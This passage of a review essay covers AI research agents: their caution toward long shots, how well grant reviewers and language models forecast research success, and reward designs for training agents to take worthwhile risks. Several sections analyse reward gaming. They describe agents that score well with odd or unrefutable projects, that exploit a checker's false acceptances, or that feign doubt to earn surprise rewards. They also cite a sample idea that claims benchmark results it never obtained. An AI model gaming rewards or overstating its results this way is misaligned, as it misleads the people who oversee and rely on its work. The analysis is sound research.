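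Tang and Yang varied both the workflow for generating ideas and the model. The agents' shortfall in distance from the starting papers ranged from 0.027 to 0.144 across the five workflows, but only from 0.072 to 0.121 across the five models, so it depended more on the workflow. Their shortfall in variety depended about equally on both. No workflow or model closed either gap on average, which suggests the cause is something the models have in common or the shared task of starting from five papers.

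*IdeaTaste* also tested several workflows with each model. In machine learning systems, assigning topics to agents running Qwen3.8-27B raised the variety of their ideas from 32% to 74%, close to the human figure of 85%. Their score for matching human ideas rose only from 1.0% to 1.4%, compared with 13.6% for people. A laboratory can apparently reduce much of the repetition by assigning topics, much as a random draw does. However, agents with an assigned topic still choose different approaches from people.

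The evidence that the model matters comes mostly from Chen and colleagues. They gave nine models the same inputs, and all nine overused connecting ideas. Switching on extended reasoning raised the share of such ideas from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Evans, by contrast, reports that reasoning models explore a wider range than other models. Chen and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better, but it covers only two models and one kind of task, and it used single prompts instead of agents that could run experiments.

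In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) found that changing the one or two sentences that set an agent's research area coincided with large shifts in the questions it chose. This is evidence about the subjects agents choose, but it provides little evidence about how much risk they take. Scripps AI Enablement summarises a test in which a self-organising team of agents made 7 improvements in 93 experiments, while autoresearch made none in 100. The difference can be attributed to the workflow only if both systems used the same model.

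Newer models may also behave differently. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that many tests of research agents used older models than those used in most of the work it examines. Several of the models in these comparisons were small even by the standards of their time.

None of these studies tests the Dublin agent's tendency to become more cautious after a bold experiment fails. A laboratory could do so cheaply by giving copies of one agent research logs that are identical except for the last bold experiment. In half the logs that experiment succeeds, and in the other half an unrelated bold experiment fails for a reason that has no bearing on the next idea, such as a broken data file. If the second group still proposed fewer bold experiments, the caution would come from the model rather than the evidence.

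## Whether success can be predicted before the work is done

Even an agent with no habit of caution has to decide which long shots to try. The rules for allocating attempts require an estimate of each project's chance of success, and when that chance is low, a small error in the estimate can reverse the decision. Researchers have tested how good such estimates are by comparing them with later outcomes, first for grant reviewers and more recently for language models.

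### What grant scores predict

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 R01 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Reviewers had given each application a percentile score, where lower is better. Li and Agha compared the scores with the citations and patents that followed. They adjusted for the field, the year and the applicant's earlier publications, grants and institution, so that the scores would not seem predictive merely because reviewers recognised well-known applicants.

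A reviewer score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer papers in the most-cited 1% and 14% fewer patents. Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* quotes another economist, Lars Lefgren, who concluded that reviewers "do on average have a clue". They were slightly better at spotting exceptional work, since the same ten-point difference was associated with 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1%. Mostly, only the very best scores helped predict top papers, and the expected number hardly changed between scores of 20 and 30.

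Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalyzed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds applications with worse scores. Within that group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If one picks a grant from the more-cited half and another from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations at all. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the top fifth of applications and that a lottery then decide which of those to fund.

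The two results are compatible. In the narrower group, a ten-point difference corresponds to about 96 citations on average, but the standard deviation of citations across all the grants is 574. A difference of that size is clear across thousands of grants but almost useless for choosing between two. It is also small compared with what a long shot requires. A 22% drop is like going from a 3% chance of success to 2.3%, while a laboratory deciding whether to attempt a long shot may need to tell 3% from 0.3%. Reviewers might separate projects better across the full range of applications, but nobody can check because the rejected projects have no grant-funded results to compare.

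### How reviewers score unfamiliar ideas

Reviewers may also judge long shots differently from other work. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The researchers randomly assigned 15 of the 150 short proposals on endocrine-related disease to each of 142 evaluators. Evaluators and applicants did not know each other's identities. The evaluators worked separately and scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact, which gave 2,130 scores.

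A librarian tagged the proposals with standard medical keywords. A proposal's novelty was the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 21 million articles. The most novel proposal was estimated to score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for this drop. Among the others, a little more novelty slightly raised the score.

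The size of the penalty is doubtful. Nobody can assign novelty at random, so the estimate depends on statistical adjustments for topic, author and presentation. Without these adjustments, the difference shrinks to 0.25 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers had the necessary data for only 689 scores, covering at most 72 proposals from one university.

The random assignment provides better evidence on how the choice of evaluator affects scores. Evaluators whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was farthest away. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more of the flaws. When they ranked the 150 proposals using only the closest specialists' scores, the average proposal moved 32 places.

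This experiment measured reviewers' scores, not how the projects turned out. The researchers acknowledge that very novel proposals may do worse on average, in which case the low scores were correct. A laboratory that converts reviewers' scores into chances of success should at least have the same people score all the competing proposals. Otherwise a long shot can lose to a safer project because a specialist happened to review the long shot.

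### Which of two ideas will win

Language models can read far more proposals than any panel, and their forecasts are easier to test in machine learning, where ideas are compared on standard benchmarks. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of getting past a chatbot's safeguards. The model had to predict which idea did better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. Both results came from the same paper, so the comparison was reasonably fair, and at least one idea in every test pair appeared after the model's training data ended.

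The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 test pairs, compared with about 52% for the untrained model.

Models often favour whichever option they read first, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Under this scoring, a model that guesses independently each time will average 25%, while one that guesses once per pair and repeats that answer will average 50%. The untrained model's 52% could therefore reflect no knowledge, or some knowledge with many inconsistent answers.

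On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system chose correctly 29 times, and a majority vote of five researchers was correct 22 times. The researchers did no better than chance, although they spent nine minutes on each judgment and about two thirds had published on the topic. But with only 45 pairs, the system's true accuracy could be from about 49% to 78%.

Wen and colleagues also tested the system on ideas that had never appeared online, half of them written by an AI agent. Experts had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. The system was right in 21 of 33 cases, which is encouraging, though the plausible range for its accuracy runs from about 45% to 80%. The main worry is that it learned which kinds of ideas tend to win instead of judging each on its merits. Wen and colleagues checked for this by testing 289 surface features, such as how specialised an idea sounded.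 The system relies partly on such cues, since its accuracy averaged 81% when the winner had the feature and 69% when it didn't.

A follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), got similar accuracy from a far smaller model. It used 11,488 pairs of ideas built from public leaderboards, each pair about a single benchmark. The trained model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 77.1%, while GPT-5, without special training, scored 61.1%. Accuracy rose from 71% when the two ideas' results differed by about one standard deviation to 86% when they differed by two.

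These pairs were easier to predict than new ones because the training and test ideas came from the same years and often the same leaderboards. When Mule and colleagues tested the same model on later results in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored 46%, and their best version scored 49%. One version's stated reason for its choice was often that an idea was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates.

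*SCIIMPACT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader kind of success. Its benchmark has 215,928 pairs of items in 19 fields, and a model has to pick the item in each pair that had more impact, as measured by citations, awards, patents, media attention, or the popularity of the code, dataset or AI model that came with a paper. Each pair appears once, in random order, so guessing scores 50%.

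| Test | Order of the two options | Score from guessing | Without special training | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Both orders, answers must agree | 25–50% | 52% (GPT-4.1) | 77% |
| Mule and colleagues | Both orders, answers must agree | 25–50% | 61% (GPT-5) | 77% |
| Zhu and colleagues | One order, chosen at random | 50% | 64% (o4-mini) | 69% |

Awards were the easiest to predict, at 84% for the best model, and patents among the hardest, at 64%. Memory may have inflated the award figure, because many of the pairs involve Nobel Prize-winning papers that a model could remember from training. For citations, awards, patents and media attention, the model also reads the abstract, which usually includes the findings. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether a model can judge finished work, which is easier than judging a plan.

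All three tests used models that are now well behind the best. Current models may forecast better, but they are harder to test because their training data includes more of the papers that contain the answers.

### Learning from earlier experiments

Forecasters can make better predictions when they see the results of earlier experiments in the same setting. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew on 2,653 experiments in nine settings, from training small language models to making a large one run faster. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much each proposed change would help. Across five settings, the rank correlation between its predictions and the real results averaged 0.51. When the model could read the records of earlier experiments in the same setting, the correlation rose to 0.77.

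Giving the model these records helped more than having it reason longer. In one setting, raising its reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89.

For a laboratory, finding the best candidates matters more than ranking all of them correctly, so the researchers also had the ranking model choose 3 experiments out of 16. When the experiments involved training a model to write code, three random choices fell an average of 4.2 percentage points short of the best available gain. The ranking model's choices fell 2.2 points short without records and 0.8 points short with them.

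Records from other settings also helped, but they could mislead a cruder statistical method that looked up similar past experiments. Variants of an optimizer called Muon had improved results in several settings, so this method predicted that one such variant would improve a system called Nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte. Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made it worse by 0.036. The language model, without any records, had predicted that the change would make it worse by 0.035.

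Wang and colleagues recommend keeping records of both failed and successful experiments. Their results are the strongest evidence that forecasts can save an agent computing time. However, every candidate was a change to a working system. Any set of 16 candidates has a best one, but a set of 16 long shots will often contain no success.

### TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn measure how good a model's choices are by how quickly they lead to results, whereas in the studies discussed so far the forecaster gives an opinion and somebody else does the research. Their benchmark, TasteVal, consists of eight unpublished AI research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single GPU and reports the results. The model then decides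 what to try next, and the process repeats until it has used 40 GPU-hours.

Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with the same coding agent and at least two people on each problem. The best human attempt on each problem became the standard for comparison.

The main score is a compute multiplier, which compares how much GPU time the model and the expert need to reach the same result:

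1. Take the final score of whichever of the two did worse.
2. Find how many GPU-hours the better one needed to reach that score. The worse one counts as having used its full 40 hours.
3. Divide the expert's hours by the model's.

If the model reaches the expert's final 40-hour score after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model does worse, and the expert passes the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The benchmark takes the geometric mean of six runs on each problem, then of the results for the eight problems, so a multiplier of 4 on one problem and 0.25 on another average out to 1. Recent models are often far ahead of the expert or far behind, so the researchers compare them with another AI model of about the same age and convert the result.

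The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, has a multiplier of 2.3, so it needs about 17 GPU-hours to get as far as the best expert gets in 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37) because there are only eight problems, and a model's multipliers on them can differ by orders of magnitude. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months, so the recent gains are mostly in speed.

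This is good evidence that the best models now design experiments as well as experienced researchers, at least when they are given a problem and a score. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, so a bad choice shows up almost at once. Since the problem is already chosen, a model can do very well on the benchmark without taking a long shot. Neither the models nor the experts seem to have taken one. An AI reviewer classified 540 of the models' chosen submissions, about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs and all the experts' chosen submissions, and found no component without precedent in any of them.

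Feedback also explains part of the models' success. When the researchers hid the scoring rule and the validation data on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts, who never attempted this harder version, might have slowed down too.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested forecasting directly, by giving models the description of an experiment and the results of earlier ones from the same run, and asking them to predict its score. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation between identical experiments makes an average error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models have closed about half the gap between those two figures. They are weaker at judging whether a result reflects a real effect or chance. The strongest experts measured how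 much scores varied between identical experiments and ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. An agent with this weakness could mistake a lucky result for the first sign that a long shot is working.

### Why rare successes are harder to forecast

When two ordinary ideas compete on a benchmark, one of them wins, so the forecaster learns something from every pair. If two long shots each have a 3% chance of success, both will fail about 94% of the time, leaving no winner to predict. Existing tests mostly exclude such pairs and include almost no projects that led to nothing. Wen and colleagues drop ties, and Zhu and colleagues build their citation pairs only from papers with at least ten citations.

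It also takes far more data to check a forecast of something rare. About 25 pairs are usually enough to show that a forecaster with 77% accuracy is better than chance. Showing that projects rated at 3% succeed more often than projects rated at 1% takes about 1,500 finished projects, half with each rating. At the 103 hours per idea that experts spent on the unpublished ideas, 1,500 projects would take more than 150,000 hours. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because if 3% of long shots succeed, a forecaster who predicts that every one will fail is right 97% of the time.

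A forecaster doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful, though. Suppose one approves 77% of the long shots that would succeed and 23% of those that would fail. If 3% of the long shots would succeed overall, about 9% of the approved ones will. More than nine in ten of those still fail, but an agent that attempts only approved long shots gets about three times as many successes for the same effort. None of the studies shows that a forecaster this accurate exists for long shots.

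Forecasts are probably less accurate for long shots, because models forecast best when they have seen many similar experiments, and a long shot often has few close precedents. The small model's accuracy fell from 77% to 46% when the field and the date changed. Records can also be misleading, as they were with Nanochat, and an idea that would overturn a field's usual methods will get a low score from a forecaster trained on which methods usually win.

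The hardest problem is that projects nobody attempts have no outcome. If a laboratory attempts only the proposals its forecaster rates highly, it will learn which of those fail, but not which of the rejected proposals would have succeeded. Retraining the forecaster on those results will not correct the wrong rejections, and may make it more confident in them.

A laboratory can get around this by attempting a random sample of the proposals it would otherwise reject. With long shots, the sample has to be large. If the rejected proposals each have a 3% chance of success, 50 attempts will all fail 22% of the time, and the laboratory could wrongly conclude that its forecaster was right to reject them. With 150 attempts, the chance that all of them fail drops to 1%.

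Such a sample is practical where attempts take a few minutes or cost a few hundred dollars. In its mathematics run, OpenAI went further and attempted every problem on its list, whatever the odds. If the full list were public, including the failures, researchers could test whether any forecaster would have predicted the successes.

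## Specifying and training a taste for worthwhile risk

OpenAI could attempt all 4,000 problems because each attempt needed few resources. A laboratory that has the resources for only some of its long shots must get its agents to choose the worthwhile ones. It can write this preference as a rule, build it into the training score, learn it from the record of past research, or reward agents for surprising results. Under each method, agents can still find ways to score well with projects that are merely odd, merely popular or impossible to refute.

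### Quotas and written preferences

The simplest rule is a quota, such as Safdar and Saadeldin's untested proposal that every k-th experiment use a new mechanism. In a run of 100 experiments, setting k to 10 gives ten such attempts. If each has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 26%. Setting k to 3 gives 33 attempts and raises that chance to 63%.

A quota rewards an agent for doing something different, so the agent can meet it with an experiment that is merely odd, or with a fashionable mechanism copied from a recent paper and new only to the project. Zhong and colleagues found that agents can be poor judges of novelty, so someone other than the agent should decide what counts as new.

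The quota also works poorly with a keep-or-revert loop. A new mechanism may need several rounds of tuning before it beats a design the agent has refined for weeks, but the quota gives it a single experiment. Reserving a share of the budget, such as a fifth of the GPU time, would let the agent keep tuning a new mechanism for longer. Safdar and Saadeldin also suggest keeping a few rival designs and dividing the experiments among them. They also suggest using a minority of experiments to return to an earlier design or combine two ideas that failed separately.

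Specific instructions may work better than a general call for boldness. The brief for the last phase of the Dublin project listed five example directions, and the agent tried adaptations of all five, although it kept returning to small variations. But with this approach, people have to think of the long shots themselves.

*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* describes a more detailed way to write down a preference. The system extends Karpathy's loop to study how well simulated four-legged robots navigate in new conditions. A component called kkanbu stores the user's research taste as a knowledge graph, a network of items joined by labelled links. Only kkanbu may make subjective judgements, and the other agents do mechanical work. Each experiment has a card that pairs its prediction with its outcome, and the agents cannot rewrite the card afterwards. The loop found a bottleneck that the project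 had overlooked, revived an approach it had dropped and refuted one of its own hypotheses.

The cards make it harder to get credit for a claim that no result could refute, because the agent has to commit to a prediction first. The graph gives less protection against odd or popular projects, since it reflects the user's own preferences. A cautious user will therefore get a cautious agent, and if a user has never considered how much failure to accept, the graph will have no such preference to store.

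### What happens when training rewards the average

Unlike a rule, which constrains an agent from outside, training changes what the agent tends to propose. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, each gets a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The usual goal is to maximize the average reward.

In the earlier example, the safe project (a 0.9 chance of a result worth 4) averages 3.6 and the long shot (a 0.03 chance of 100) averages 3.0, so training pushes the model toward safe projects rather than a mixture of the two. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising an average forces a model to concentrate on a few outcomes even when the learning works perfectly.

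*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) trained a language model, Qwen3-30B, to propose changes to two programs. One program trains a small language model from scratch, and the other teaches a model to solve maths problems. An automated system wrote and ran the code for each proposed change, and the result became the reward. Changes whose code failed to run received no reward.

On the maths program, average accuracy rose from 25% to 34% over 40 rounds of training, but the best idea in each round did not clearly improve. The unmodified program already scored 48%, so much of the gain may have come from the model proposing ideas that were easier to run. The model also wrote less and less reasoning before each idea, probably because ideas with longer reasoning more often failed to run.

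On the other program, the model came to rely on replacing a standard normalisation step with a different one and averaging successive versions of the trained network. Together, these two simple ideas grew from 51 of 128 proposals to 119. The researchers briefly tried penalising ideas for being similar to one another, but stopped after seeing no clear benefit early on.

### Rewarding the best of several tries

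Developers can instead reward the best of k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers call this probability pass@k when an automatic checker marks each attempt right or wrong.

Raising a model's chance of solving a problem on a single try from 3% to 4% raises its chance of solving it at least once in ten tries by about 7 percentage points. Raising the single-try chance from 50% to 51% adds less than 0.02 points, because at least one of the ten tries would almost always have succeeded anyway. Training for the best of ten therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves.

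The formula counts successes without regard to their size. A reward that favours rare large successes has to be the value of the best result, which in the example is the payoff times 1 − (1 − p)^k. The safe project scores higher with one try (3.6 to 3.0), but the long shot scores higher with two (5.9 to 4.0).

*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a simple method for training on such a reward. It divides the attempts into groups of k and scores each group as a unit. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, use the attempts more efficiently. One version of their method considers every possible set of k attempts in a batch and credits each attempt with how much it raises the best result in the sets that contain it.

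Suppose a batch contains three attempts, worth 4, 4 and 100, and k is 2. The attempt worth 100 raises the best result by 96 in both of its pairs. The attempts worth 4 get no credit, because the other attempt in each of their pairs is at least as good. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) found that Walder and Karkhanis's formulas can give attempts too much credit, and proposed a correction.

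Walder and Karkhanis illustrate the effect on risk with a reward that rises as a number approaches 1 and drops to zero beyond it, like a prize for stopping a car as close as possible to a cliff edge. When k is larger, the best policy is to aim closer to 1 and let more attempts exceed it.

They also trained Gemma 2 9B, a small language model, on maths problems. Training for the best of eight tries instead of a single try raised the share of problems solved within eight tries from 37.1% to 42.6%, but lowered the share solved on the first try from 22.2% to 20.7%. Changing the number of tries during training improved both measures.

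*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains how best-of-k training, which rewards a model for solving a problem at least once in k tries, can lower its success on the first try. On any single problem, training for one try and training for several push the model in the same direction. But the model uses the same weights for every problem, and a change that helps with a hard problem can hurt on easier ones. Best-of-k training emphasizes the hard problems, so first-try success can fall more on the easier problems than it rises on the hard ones. A laboratory that trains agents for long shots should therefore check that they can still do incremental work.

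Best-of-k rewards also magnify errors in checking. If a checker wrongly accepts 1% of worthless attempts, a set of ten will contain at least one false success about 10% of the time, and a set of 100 will contain one about 63% of the time. An agent could then score well with projects that are merely odd, if they are odd in a way that the checker wrongly accepts. If the score comes from a reader's opinion instead of a test, projects that are impossible to refute can score well too.

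### Training on one problem at a time

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, apply this approach to open research problems. Their system, TTT-Discover, keeps training a language model while it works on a single problem. Only the best solution matters, so the model can have a very low average reward and still succeed. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks earlier solutions to build on. It favours those that have led to the best single results, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried.
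2. The model writes 512 new solutions.
3. A program scores each one.
4. Training gives each solution a weight proportional to e^(βR), where R is its score and β controls how much the highest scores dominate.

After 50 rounds, the model has made 25,600 attempts at a cost of about $500.

*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) explains that this objective approaches the average reward when β is close to zero and the best possible reward when β is very large. In the running example, a project's value under this weighting is (1/β) ln E[e^(βR)], where E is the average over all outcomes and R is the payoff before costs.

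| What training rewards | Safe project | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Best of two tries | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Best of ten tries | 4.0 | 26.3 |
| Exponential weighting, β = 0.01 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Exponential weighting, β = 0.1 | 3.7 | 64.9 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found no fixed value of β that worked well across tasks. A high β made early training unstable, and a low one gave late improvements too little weight. Their system therefore adjusts β during training.

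TTT-Discover beat the best known results on nearly every problem the researchers tried, in mathematics, GPU programming, algorithm contests and biology. They also tested parts of the method on one GPU programming task, where the goal is to write the fastest possible program.

| Method | Fastest program, in microseconds |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1,203 |
| Best human entry | 1,371 |
| Fixed β | 1,484 |
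| Average reward | 1,986 |
| No training, but building on earlier solutions | 2,061 |
| Full training, but starting from nothing each time | 5,274 |

Training on the average result was barely better than no training. This is good evidence for rewarding the best result, though it comes from a single task. Building on earlier solutions mattered even more, and an agent can do that without any change to its training.

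The method needs graded scores. Many long shots score zero until they fully work, so all 512 attempts may fail to score and leave the model with nothing to learn from. *CURIO* (2026) adds that strongly emphasizing high scores may reduce exploration of promising directions that score badly at first.

A method that searches for the most extreme score may also exploit flaws in the scoring. TTT-Discover improved a program that removes noise from gene activity measurements, but Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the result, warned that better scores on such tasks may not lead to new biological insights.

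### Learning taste from citations

Most research ideas have no program that can score them. A reward model can take its place. It is a model that learns to score outputs, and developers use its scores to train another model. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built one from citation counts:

1. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same time. They kept a pair if one paper had at least 8 more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.
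2. They trained a language model, the judge, to read both titles and abstracts and predict which paper had more citations. It earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. They gave another model, the proposer, a highly cited paper from 2025 and had it write several ideas for follow-up research.
4. The judge compared each idea with all the others for that paper. An idea's reward was the share of these comparisons that it won.

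The best judge picked the more-cited paper in 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training and slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. It did equally well on papers from 2025, published after its training data ended, but scored 70.6% on biology preprints, which its training data did not include.

The proposer's results are harder to interpret. Three other language models compared its ideas with those of the same model before training, and the trained version won 81.5% of the time. But when Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had learned nothing from citations, the proposer still won 73.0% of the time. Most of the improvement over an even split therefore did not depend on citations. The proposer may partly have learned to write ideas that language models rate highly. Nobody has tested whether any of the ideas work.

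Popular projects can do well under this reward. Highly novel papers tend to collect citations late, so they probably do worse than they deserve in the pairs of recent papers. The judge also sees only a title and abstract, so a well-worded idea that no experiment could refute has no obvious disadvantage.

### What a pairwise label leaves out

A label that records only which of two papers has more citations leaves out how many more it has. A paper with 30 citations and a paper with 3,000 get the same label when each is paired with a paper that has 20. This may not matter much for choosing between ordinary projects, but the chance of a very large success is the main reason to attempt a long shot, and the label omits that size.

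Suppose a judge has to predict whether the safe project or the long shot in the example will turn out better. The safe project does better 87% of the time, the long shot does better 3% of the time, and otherwise both fail. An accurate judge should therefore pick the safe project, even if the long shot's payoff were 100,000 instead of 100. A proposer that learns from these verdicts has no reason to suggest the long shot. The real training pairs also exclude projects that never became papers, so the judge can't learn how often long shots fail.

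Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, keep some information about the size of an idea's impact. They sorted about 100,000 computer science papers into five bands by citations per year, with the top band starting at 40. Their reward model predicts the band from a research goal and an idea for reaching it. It predicted the exact band 48% of the time and was within one band 91% of the time. During training, each idea is compared only with others for the same goal, so a popular goal gives it no advantage.

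The reward still favours safe choices. It rises in equal steps from 0 for the lowest band to 5 for the highest, with 3.75 for the second-highest. A gamble between the top and bottom bands is therefore better than a guaranteed place in the second-highest only if the chance of reaching the top is above 75%. An idea that would attract 4,000 citations a year gets no more reward than one that would attract 40. The reward also depends only on the band the model predicts, so an idea with a 3% chance of the top band and a 97% chance of the bottom one would normally get nothing.

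Kale and colleagues had three language models judge whether each generated idea was impactful compared with the original paper's idea. By majority vote, the share judged impactful rose from 30.7% before training to 51.7% after it. But the judges disagreed widely, with GPT-4.1 approving 82% of the trained model's ideas and GPT-5.1 approving 20%. One sample idea, a method for detecting faked faces, includes the claim that it achieves the best performance on two benchmarks, although it was only a proposal. If judges treat such claims as evidence, an agent can raise its score by promising good results.

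In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used journals' decisions instead of citations. They reduced articles from eight social sciences to short pitches that gave the research question and theory but not the methods, results or authors' names, and trained models to predict which of four tiers of journal had published each article. Leaving out the results makes this a fairer test of judgment, since nobody has results when choosing a project.

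Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best models' accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, the best model scored 59.2%. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6% on the pitches where the vote was not tied.

A model that learns from journals' decisions will also learn their biases. If leading journals avoid risky work, the model will probably rate it lower too. Standards also change over time. In management, a model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent ones, while the same type of model trained on newer articles scored 58.3%. The tiers also don't measure the size of a success, because an ordinary article and one that founds a new field get the same label if they appear in the same journal. Gong and colleagues trained only judges, so it is unclear what a proposer would learn from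 those judges.

To judge long shots, a reward model would need to learn from failures and from the actual size of each success. It would also have to predict the probability of each outcome, including unlikely ones, instead of predicting only the most likely one. A laboratory could start building a dataset of these outcomes from its own agents' logs, but it would need many attempts because large successes are so rare.

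### Rewarding novelty and surprise

Another approach is to reward novelty instead of success. In novelty search, which the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley described in 2011, a program scores each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from that of earlier candidates. Their best-known test used simulated robots in a maze with dead ends close to the exit. The search usually got stuck in those dead ends when it rewarded robots for finishing near the exit, but one of the robots usually got out when it rewarded them for reaching new places. The robots had to move away from the exit before they could reach it, and some long shots similarly lower a score before they raise it.

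A search for novelty will probably reach the exit of a small maze eventually, because the maze has only so many new places to visit. Research has no such limit, so an agent could keep producing new but worthless experiments indefinitely. Projects that are merely odd therefore score very well on novelty.

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, raise a similar objection to rewarding diversity and propose rewarding surprise instead. A hypothesis scores only if evidence changes the model's mind about it:

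1. A language model proposes a hypothesis about a dataset, such as one on freshwater fish or mortgages.
2. The system asks the model many times whether the hypothesis is true and counts the answers.
3. Agents write and run code to test the hypothesis on the data.
4. The system shows the model the results and asks again.
5. If the model's average belief has moved from one side of 50% to the other, the result counts as a surprise.

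Suppose the model answers "true" 2 times out of 10 before the test and 10 times out of 10 afterwards. The system combines both sets of answers, so its estimate of the model's belief rises from 25% to 59%, and the result counts as a surprise. With only 7 "true" answers afterwards, the estimate would reach 45% and the result would not count. Bayesian surprise, the full measure, is the distance between the model's beliefs before and after the test, but the search gives every surprise the same reward.

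Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on 21 datasets, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods. In a study with experts of more than 500 hypotheses, 67% of the findings that surprised the model also surprised the experts.

This reward handles hypotheses that can't be refuted better than the others, because a hypothesis earns nothing unless a result can change the model's belief. It also gives popular ideas no built-in advantage. But odd hypotheses can still earn rewards by chance. If an agent tests 500 false hypotheses and each has a 5% chance of appearing true, about 25 will, and they may all count as surprises if the model had doubted them. A laboratory should therefore retest surprising findings on new data before crediting the agent.

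Rewarding surprise also does little to encourage long shots. If the model's probabilities are accurate and each test settles the question, a hypothesis it rates 3% likely will produce a surprise 3% of the time, and one it rates 45% likely will do so 45% of the time. An agent maximizing surprises should therefore test hypotheses that are close to 50% likely. To make the 3% hypothesis attractive, the reward would have to include how much the finding would matter.

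*AutoDiscovery* uses surprise to guide a search, not to train the model. Training on surprise would create a new way to cheat, because a model could learn to express doubt about hypotheses it expects to be true.

*CURIO* uses a form of surprise in training. A second model learns to predict how the proposer's internal state changes as it writes. When the proposer chooses an unlikely token, it earns a bonus that depends on how wrong the prediction was. The bonus measures how hard the change was to predict, not whether the idea is new, so nonsense could earn it too. But the proposer also receives a reward for the task itself, and nonsense should do badly there. A laboratory could similarly use novelty or surprise to suggest what an agent tries next, and give most of the reward for results that pass a check.

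## Checking an agent's choices against human judgment

However a laboratory trains its agents, it must check whether they choose the projects it would want. Some researchers think people should keep choosing the problems even if agents become better at it. Others think people lack both the time and the judgment to review everything an agent proposes. Comparing agents' choices with experts' choices can help, but only if the laboratory can tell why the agents and experts disagree.

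### Who should choose the problems

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) make the fullest case for human choice. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, but argue that people should still decide which questions matter. In their view, a question's importance depends on human interests, which people work out by deliberating with one another. They compare setting research priorities to holding an election, which would still be necessary even if an AI could predict the result perfectly, because the result gets its authority from the citizens who take part.

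People also have a practical need to check an AI system without relying on the system itself, because a system that is accurate today might make mistakes in a new field or pursue aims that people don't share.

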